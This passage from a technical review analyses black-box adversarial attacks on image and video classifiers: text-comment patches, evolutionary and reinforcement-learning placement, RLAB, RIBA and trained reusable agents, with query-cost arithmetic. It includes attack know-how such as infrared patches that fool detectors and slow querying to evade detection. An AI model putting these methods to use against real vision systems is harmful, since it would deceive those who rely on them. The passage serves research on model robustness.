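| HMDB-51 | C3D | 91.2% | 6.4% | 3,122 | 92.2% | 13.5% | 2,500 | 83.3% |
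| HMDB-51 | LRCN | 99.0% | 4.8% | 980 | 96.9% | 12.1% | 1,250 | 93.9% |
| HMDB-51 | I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 4.8% | 949 | 100.0% | 11.5% | 760 | 98.0% |

The comments fooled the models on at least 90% of the videos in every test and covered less than 8% of the picture. But some of the models were weak even before any attack. On HMDB-51, I3D-Slow classified only 34.9% of videos correctly and LRCN 37.4%. C3D was the most accurate model on both datasets and also the hardest to fool.

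Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack fools more videos than PatchAttack with fewer queries and less area. Their attack did use less area in all six tests, but the square fooled about one more video in each of two tests and used fewer queries in three.

One of those three may be a misprint, because the table gives 1,673 queries for both LRCN and I3D-Slow on UCF-101. Chen and colleagues write that on C3D and LRCN the agent needed over 22% fewer queries than basin hopping, another search method. But basin hopping took 1,335 queries for LRCN on UCF-101, so 1,673 would be an increase. The savings in the other three cases are 39% or more, so the 22% probably refers to LRCN on UCF-101, which would put the true count near 1,040.

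The square also leaves out much of PatchAttack. It is a single white patch whose position and transparency the agent chooses, without MPA's multiple rectangles or TPA's textures. The experiment shows that four strips of text beat one blank square, but it does not show that placing patches jointly beats TPA's patch-by-patch method.

The square was meant to have the same area as the four comments but covered about twice as much. A likely reason is that a comment may start up to its full width outside the frame, so part of its text never appears. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to comments being more scattered, but scattering alone doesn't reduce the covered area.

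An independent re-test removes most of this difference. *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the comments with a coloured rectangle placed by PatchAttack's method, on 100 UCF-101 videos. On C3D, the comments fooled the model on 83% of videos and covered 7.5% of the picture, while the rectangle fooled it on 71% and covered 6.8%. On I3D, the comments fooled the model on 82% of videos and covered 6.6%, while the rectangle fooled it on 66% and covered 5.7%. The comments also used fewer queries on both models, so spreading text over the picture does seem to help.

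The comments also worked better than the square against Local Gradients Smoothing, the filter that TPA evaded on photos. With the filter applied to every frame, they succeeded on 67.9% to 93.9% of videos, compared with 54.2% to 75.5% for the square. Chen and colleagues suggest text-removal software as a more suitable defence.

### How much the agent learns

Chen and colleagues compared the agent with random comment placement, a control missing from PatchAttack's own experiments, and gave random placement as many trials as the agent had queries. The agent's fooling rate was 21 percentage points higher on C3D with UCF-101, but only one to eight points higher in the other five tests.

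In the easiest tests the agent had almost no time to learn. Each video takes at least one batch of 500 queries, and an untrained policy produces the first batch. These attacks averaged 949 or 980 queries, less than two batches, so the policy was updated less than once per video on average before the attack ended.

The 21-point gap on C3D is better evidence of learning, but its size depends on how Chen and colleagues matched the trials. The comparison is fair if they matched them video by video. But if random placement got the agent's average of 4,273 trials on every video, the agent could use several times as many queries on the hard videos, which would explain some of its lead.

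### Taking the scores away

An attacker often sees only the predicted label. Jiang, Chen and colleagues, who object to TPA's use of training data, tested how score-based patch attacks perform in this setting. They ran the comment attack with scores and with labels only, allowing at most 10,000 queries per video. They attacked C3D and two newer networks, NL (Non-local) and TPN, using videos from UCF-101 and the larger Kinetics-400.

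| Videos | Victim | Fooled, with scores | Fooled, labels only | Queries, with scores | Queries, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 70.9% | 59.4% | 4,222 | 4,821 |
| UCF-101 | NL | 78.2% | 68.3% | 3,405 | 5,059 |
| UCF-101 | TPN | 82.1% | 65.3% | 3,151 | 5,724 |
| Kinetics-400 | C3D | 90.3% | 81.1% | 2,217 | 3,003 |
| Kinetics-400 | NL | 73.7% | 60.7% | 4,252 | 6,820 |
| Kinetics-400 | TPN | 64.9% | 67.6% | 5,966 | 5,597 |

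Without scores, the fooling rate fell by 9 to 17 points in five tests and rose slightly in the sixth.

When the model returns only labels, the agent gets the same feedback from a placement that nearly works as from one that does nothing. It therefore has nothing to learn from until a placement succeeds, which ends the search.

The label-only agent should therefore behave much like random placement. Consistent with this, losing the scores weakened the attack about as much as replacing the agent with random draws did in Chen and colleagues' harder tests. But the label-only attack still fooled 59% to 81% of videos, because random comments often work and the attacker can still make thousands of guesses.

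The same experiment included TPA with labels only, using frames from a video of the target class instead of the texture dictionary. It produced the target class on 52% to 83% of videos, with patches covering 14% to 37% of the picture. Evidently, an agent that can't learn can still succeed if the patches are large enough and contain good evidence for the target.

Jiang and colleagues' own attack, STDE, doesn't need the victim's scores because it uses the label to check whether an attack works and patch area to measure improvement. It keeps a population of 15 candidates, each of which lists a rectangle for every frame and marks the frames that receive one. Every starting candidate fools the victim. STDE then combines candidates and keeps a new one if it still fools the victim and improves on the worst in the population, mostly by covering less area.

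For non-targeted attacks, STDE covered 0.7% to 6.1% of the video and took 1,800 to 2,800 queries. For targeted attacks, it covered 7% to 26% and took 2,700 to 8,300 queries. STDE succeeded on every video partly because its search starts from successful patches and has no limit on area, so the areas are more informative than the success rate.

Jiang and colleagues also used their evolutionary search to place white comments, which allows a comparison with the agent on the same type of patch. Evolution did better when only labels were available, fooling C3D on 65.3% of UCF-101 videos compared with 59.4% for the agent, with the same area covered. With scores, the agent reached 70.9%, though it covered slightly more area.

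The evolutionary version's reported average of 1,229 queries is not comparable with the agent's 4,821. The evolutionary version failed on 34.7% of videos, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries would have made its average at least 3,470.

Published fooling rates for the comment attack on C3D and UCF-101 also vary widely. The attack fooled 80.2% of videos when Chen and colleagues tuned it, 90.1% in their main test with the same settings, 83% in Cao and colleagues' re-test and 70.9% in Jiang and colleagues'. The last figure is probably lower partly because of the 10,000-query limit. The samples were small and each group attacked its own copy of C3D, so a difference of a few points between two video attacks means little.

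### White text rarely hits a target

Chen and colleagues tested only non-targeted attacks. When Cao and colleagues gave the agent a target class, the comments produced that class on 16% of videos with C3D and 14% with I3D, after about 33,000 queries on average. The coloured rectangle succeeded on 6% and 2%. The target's score was usually still very low when the reward stopped improving, and larger batches mostly just added queries. This fits the results on photos, where plain patches rarely produced the target class, whichever method placed them.

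Filling the letters with frames from a video of the target class helps only a little. When Jiang and colleagues did this with their comments, the classifier assigned the target class to 23.8% of videos, compared with 17.8% for white comments covering the same 23.4% of the picture. Rectangles filled the same way succeeded on every video while covering 18.7% of the picture. Thin letters probably cut the target's parts and contours into pieces too small for the classifier to recognise.

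Cao and colleagues' own attack places one logo near a corner of the video. The agent chooses one of several logos, its position and size, and one of several styles that the attacker prepared by querying the victim model. The agent alone made the model output the target class on 5% to 9% of videos. Most of the targeted success came from a second search, which changed the logo's pixels step by step and raised the rate to between 31% and 58%.

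### Other agents that place several patches

A later paper, *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), divides the placement between two agents. One picks the frames to attack, and the other picks a small square in each by choosing a large tile and then a smaller tile inside it, which shortens the search. Both receive a shared reward based on the victim model's score, plus rewards of their own, for example for choosing few frames or regions with movement.

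This attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels to the squares instead of pasting a picture on them. The version with dead pixels fooled four video models on 81% to 99% of videos, with 203 to 2,602 queries on average. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report the average change per pixel rather than the covered area, so nobody can compare its coverage with that of the comments. They conclude that larger squares need fewer queries, but in four of their eight comparisons the 5 × 5 squares needed fewer than the 13 × 13 ones.

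*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) presents RLAB, an attack in which the agent decides how many squares of a photo to change, but not which ones. RLAB divides the photo into 2 × 2-pixel squares and ranks them by how much distorting each one changes the true class's score. At each step, the agent chooses how many of the top-ranked squares to distort, up to eight, and how many earlier distortions to remove. Removing distortions lets it correct early mistakes, which TPA can't do.

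RLAB fooled ResNet-50 on every test photo with an average of 178 queries, but that average apparently leaves out the inputs used to rank which squares of the photo to distort. A 224 × 224 photo contains 12,544 squares of 2 × 2 pixels, and the ranking requires the victim model's score with each one distorted. Sarkar and colleagues describe this step as a single parallel operation on a graphics card, but an attacker who pays a commercial service for every image would have to count each input.

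For infrared cameras, *Infrared Adversarial Patch Generation Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) attaches equal-sized gray blocks to an object and uses reinforcement learning to improve their arrangement. The blocks can be made of materials that emit different amounts of infrared radiation, which makes them cheap and durable. The attack lowered the average accuracy of the YOLOv5 object detector from 95.7% to 45.4% and succeeded 68.3% of the time. *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (2025) uses one-step reinforcement learning to change scattered pixels instead of patches, arguing that scattered pixels suit adversarial attacks better.

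An attacker can also enlarge one patch instead of adding more, as the detector attack PATCH-BANDIT does in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. On YOLOv5, it had succeeded on 20% to 30% of images by the time the patch was 40 pixels wide and on 65% to 70% by 160 pixels. Its query count is doubtful because the paper reports a median of 49 in a comparison with earlier attacks but 1,079 for the same setting in the main results table, where the joint cost implies about 82.

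The comment attack could similarly start with two comments and add more only when the search stalls. Two comments were enough for 69 of the 101 videos in Chen and colleagues' tuning test and covered 4.1% of the picture, compared with 7.3% for four. They didn't try this approach, so it is unclear whether the smaller area would justify the queries used on failed searches with two comments.

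## Agents that reuse what they learned on earlier images

TPA trains a new agent for every patch on every image and then discards it. An attacker who wants to get 1,000 photos past the same classifier must therefore repeat the whole process for each photo. For TPA's targeted attack on ResNet50 with 4% patches, this takes about 8.6 million queries in total. Some newer attacks train one agent on many images and then use it on new ones.

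### Why TPA's task is close to a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning usually deals with tasks that take many steps. In chess, a move changes the board, so its value depends on the positions that follow. A TPA agent has a simpler task because every attempt starts from the same picture, which the attacker restores each time. The five numbers that describe a patch therefore amount to a single choice with a single reward.

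Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In TPA, each agent works on one fixed picture, so an attack with three patches is three bandit problems in a row. It is not a single bandit problem because each finished patch stays on the picture and changes the task for the next agent.

For a picture x, the agent looks for a policy π that raises the average reward

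E_a[ r(x, a) ], with the choice a drawn from π.

A reusable agent has to raise the average over many pictures,

E_x E_a[ r(x, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | x),

so its policy must take the picture as an input. This is a contextual bandit problem. The earlier example with two positions shows why the input matters. After one update the policy gave the better position a probability of 0.71. If the dog is in the same place in the next photo, keeping that policy gives the attacker a head start over 0.5. If the dog is on the other side, the better position starts at 0.29, which is worse than forgetting. An agent that sees the picture can learn "on the dog" instead of "on the left".

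*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* gives a rough idea of how much knowledge of this kind helps. It used a segmentation model, which separates objects from background, to place a ready-made patch where it covered as much of the object as possible, without querying the victim. On ResNet-50, a 50 × 50 pixel patch placed this way succeeded on 46% of images, compared with 39% for random positions and 84% for the best position on each image. Knowing the object's location therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between random and best positions. An agent trained on the victim's scores could learn more, because the segmentation model contains no information about the victim.

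### An agent trained on half of a test set

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on one half of a test set and uses it to attack the other half. The agent slightly changes a few scattered pixels at a time until the predicted label changes, and it doesn't paste any patches.

The images come from CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) and SVHN (house numbers from street photos). Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. At every step the agent receives the current image, the true label and the victim's scores. It picks five of the numbers and changes each by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker sends the result to the victim and keeps the change if the true class's score fell. The reward is the drop in the logarithm of that score. One version of the attack caps the total change to the image, and the other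 penalises it in the reward, much as MPA penalises area.

Each accepted change alters the image the agent sees next, so this is not a bandit problem. The agent learns with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how much one update can change the policy. The policy stays fixed after training, but it can still adapt to a new image because its inputs include the image and the victim's latest scores.

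Domico and colleagues measure the total change by its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, and typical values are around 0.4. Changing a 2 × 2 pixel square from black to white gives a norm of 3.5, so a limit near 0.4 rules out even a black-to-white patch that small.

The headline result is a success rate up to 17 percentage points higher than existing black-box attacks, with up to 31% fewer queries. It comes from the classifier VGG-16 on SVHN, where the agent succeeded on 65% of images with 186 queries on average, while Square Attack succeeded on 48% with 273. Square Attack is a random search like Patch-RS, but it makes faint changes across the whole image. The query averages cover only successful attacks, so counting the failures would probably widen the agent's lead.

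However, the agent also changed the images more, with an average L2 norm of 0.42 against 0.30. Part of its lead may therefore come from the looser limit, just as a patch attack may do better with a larger patch. On some tests with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the agent did worse than Square Attack.

An earlier version of the paper has a more even comparison, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50. The agent attacked 5,000 images in a row and learned as it went:

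| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, first 100 images | 65.6% | 1,279 | 0.361 |
| Agent, last 100 images | 82.2% | 831 | 0.411 |
| Square Attack | 69.1% | 784 | 0.425 |

The nearly untrained agent fooled the victim model on two thirds of the images. This is plausible, since an agent that picks changes at random and keeps the helpful ones is doing a random search. Training raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points and cut the median number of queries by a third. After training, the agent succeeded more often than Square Attack while changing the images by a similar amount, but it didn't use fewer queries.

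The capped version succeeded 75% of the time on both the training images and images outside the training half. The other version succeeded 87% of the time on training images and 85% on the rest. This is good evidence that a policy can generalize across images from one dataset.

### RLAB's reusable agent

RLAB, the attack by Sarkar and colleagues that distorts small squares of a photo, also trains its agent in advance. The agent learned on 80% of the validation images and attacked images from the other 20%. It decides how many squares to distort, and at each step it can choose among filters that add noise or dead pixels, blur the square or change its brightness.

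In attacks on ResNet-50 that used one filter at a time, dead pixels needed 75 queries on average and noise needed 166. But dead pixels changed the image more than five times as much, with an average L2 norm of 13.58 instead of 2.48.

RLAB's agent doesn't seem to carry over much knowledge about pictures. It can learn when to make large or small changes, but the attacker has to rank each new photo's squares to find where that photo is vulnerable.

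Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023) state in an earlier paper on the same attack, *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, that they repeat the ranking at every step. If each square needs its own input, 178 steps take about 2.2 million inputs per photo. Larger squares of 32 × 32 pixels would leave only 49 to test, so an average of 114 steps would take about 5,600 inputs, but the average change to the image is then about 25 times as large.

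### Reusing queries instead of agents

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that instead trains a separate agent for every image, as TPA does, but learns far more from each query. RIBA also adds a faint change to the whole image instead of pasting patches.

RIBA treats the attack openly as a one-step problem. The image never changes between attempts, so Krone and colleagues end every episode after one step and remove the image from the agent's inputs. What remains are two small models. The actor stores a mean and a spread for each of 3,072 numbers and draws a perturbation (a pattern of small changes) from them. The critic predicts the reward for a given perturbation. After five random perturbations to start with, the attack repeats this loop:

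1. The actor draws a perturbation, and the attacker adds it to the image and queries the victim.
2. The attacker computes the reward, which is the logarithm of the highest wrong class's score minus the logarithm of the true class's score. The attack ends if the label has changed.
3. The attacker stores the perturbation and its reward with all the earlier ones.
4. The critic takes 40 training steps on samples from this store.
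5. The actor takes 120 training steps towards perturbations that the critic rates highly.

Only step 1 needs the victim model. RIBA makes 160 updates per query, whereas TPA uses each reward for only one update and, in the settings its creators recommended for the re-test, makes one update per 400 queries.

The extra updates may not be the main reason for its efficiency. When Krone and colleagues cut the actor's steps from 120 to 20 per query, the average rose only from 107 queries to 120. Removing the logarithm from the reward raised it to 579. (They didn't try a single update per query, which would be closest to TPA's rule.)

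The table compares RIBA with Square Attack under the same limit on how much each pixel can change and a maximum of 10,000 queries. The query figures cover only successful attacks.

| Victim | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
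| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

RIBA is clearly better on CIFAR-10, where Krone and colleagues also tuned its settings. On ImageNet it needs more queries on average against both classifiers. On Inception-v3 its median is also higher, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries would widen the gap in means from 18 queries to about 57. On the vision transformer its median is lower but its mean is about 50% higher, so some images must need very many queries.

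Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA is stronger on difficult images because, on the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, it averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779. In the vision transformer results, however, RIBA's low median and high mean suggest that its hardest images took more queries than Square Attack's.

The one-step view also lets the attacker send several perturbations at once, because no attempt depends on the state left by the previous one. With eight at a time, RIBA needed 24 rounds instead of 107, although the total number of queries rose to about 190.

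### When training pays for itself

Suppose an agent costs T queries to train and then needs q_new queries per image, while the best attack without training needs q_old. After n images the trained agent has cost T + n · q_new and the other attack n · q_old. The trained agent is cheaper once

n > T / (q_old − q_new).

If q_new is not below q_old, training never pays for itself in queries, however many images the attacker has.

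Neither Domico and colleagues nor Sarkar and colleagues report T, but some of their settings allow rough estimates. Domico and colleagues report training for 1,200 policy updates, and the earlier version of their paper lists 4,096 steps per update and 32 parallel copies of the task. T is about 4.9 million if each update uses 4,096 queries in total, or about 157 million if each copy contributes 4,096. For RLAB, one pass over 80% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, at 178 queries each, takes 7.1 million queries. This estimate is probably too low, since an untrained agent should need more queries and the estimate leaves out the ranking.

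| Trained agent | Compared with | q_old | q_new | Estimated T | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Agents, VGG-16 on SVHN | Square Attack | 273 | 186 | 4.9 to 157 million | 56,000 to 1.8 million |
| Adversarial Agents, earlier version, ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 784 (median) | 831 (median) | 4 to 6 million | never |
| RLAB, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Square Attack | 401 | 178 | at least 7.1 million | at least 32,000 |
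| RLAB, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | TPA | 983 | 178 | at least 7.1 million | at least 8,800 |

Most attackers would have far fewer images than even the lowest of these numbers. If we count RLAB's ranking inputs as queries, its q_new exceeds q_old, so it never breaks even either. The comparison with TPA is the least fair, since TPA pastes visible patches and RLAB makes faint changes.

The formula leaves out two things that favour a trained agent. It omits any increase in success rate, which was the main gain in the earlier version of *Adversarial Agents*. It also treats training queries purely as overhead, although an attacker who needs the training images misclassified anyway gets some benefit from them.

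An attacker can also avoid sending the T training queries to the victim by training on a surrogate model. Domico and colleagues suggest this, or querying the victim slowly over a long time to avoid detection. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) treats the attack on each image as one task and trains a generator across many such tasks. This takes many queries, so it trains on a surrogate. T is then zero in victim queries, and any saving is a net saving from the first image. However, what the agent learns about the surrogate may not hold for the victim.

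An attack that needs no training, such as RIBA, is the better choice for an attacker who cares about only a few images, as Krone and colleagues expect in practice.

### What this suggests for patches

Nobody seems to have published a reinforcement-learning agent that places patches and reuses its training on new images. Three attacks come close. GDPA trains a generator that chooses both position and pattern, but it needs white-box access to a model's gradients. The 2023 follow-up to the face attack trains a network on a surrogate to predict good sticker positions for a new face. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* uses a contextual bandit to pick promising places for a patch. The paper presents the bandit as a way to avoid full reinforcement-learning training, so the bandit probably learns mostly during the attack.

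The gains in *Adversarial Agents* may not carry over to patches. Its agent makes hundreds of small changes and sees the victim's reaction to each, so it can learn to adjust to those reactions. A patch agent makes one large choice and then starts again. Training could only improve its first guess, and the segmentation result suggests that a general guess about position helps only a little. *Adversarial Agents* also used tiny images with ten possible labels, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

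But an agent could save more queries per image on patch attacks. If training uses as many queries as M ordinary attacks (T = M · q_old) and the agent then saves a share s of the queries on each image, it breaks even after M / s images, whatever q_old is. Training on 1,000 images and saving 30% would break even after about 3,300 images. For TPA's targeted attack, the agent would then save about 2,600 queries on each further image, compared with 87 in the best case for *Adversarial Agents*.

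The texture choice may be easier to reuse than the position. An attacker who wants many photos classified as "lionfish" searches the same 30 textures each time, and some of them probably work better than others on most photos. Each new agent could start from the texture probabilities that earlier agents ended with, without a separate training phase. Yang and colleagues don't report which textures their successful attacks used, but anyone who reruns TPA could record them and check whether the same few recur.
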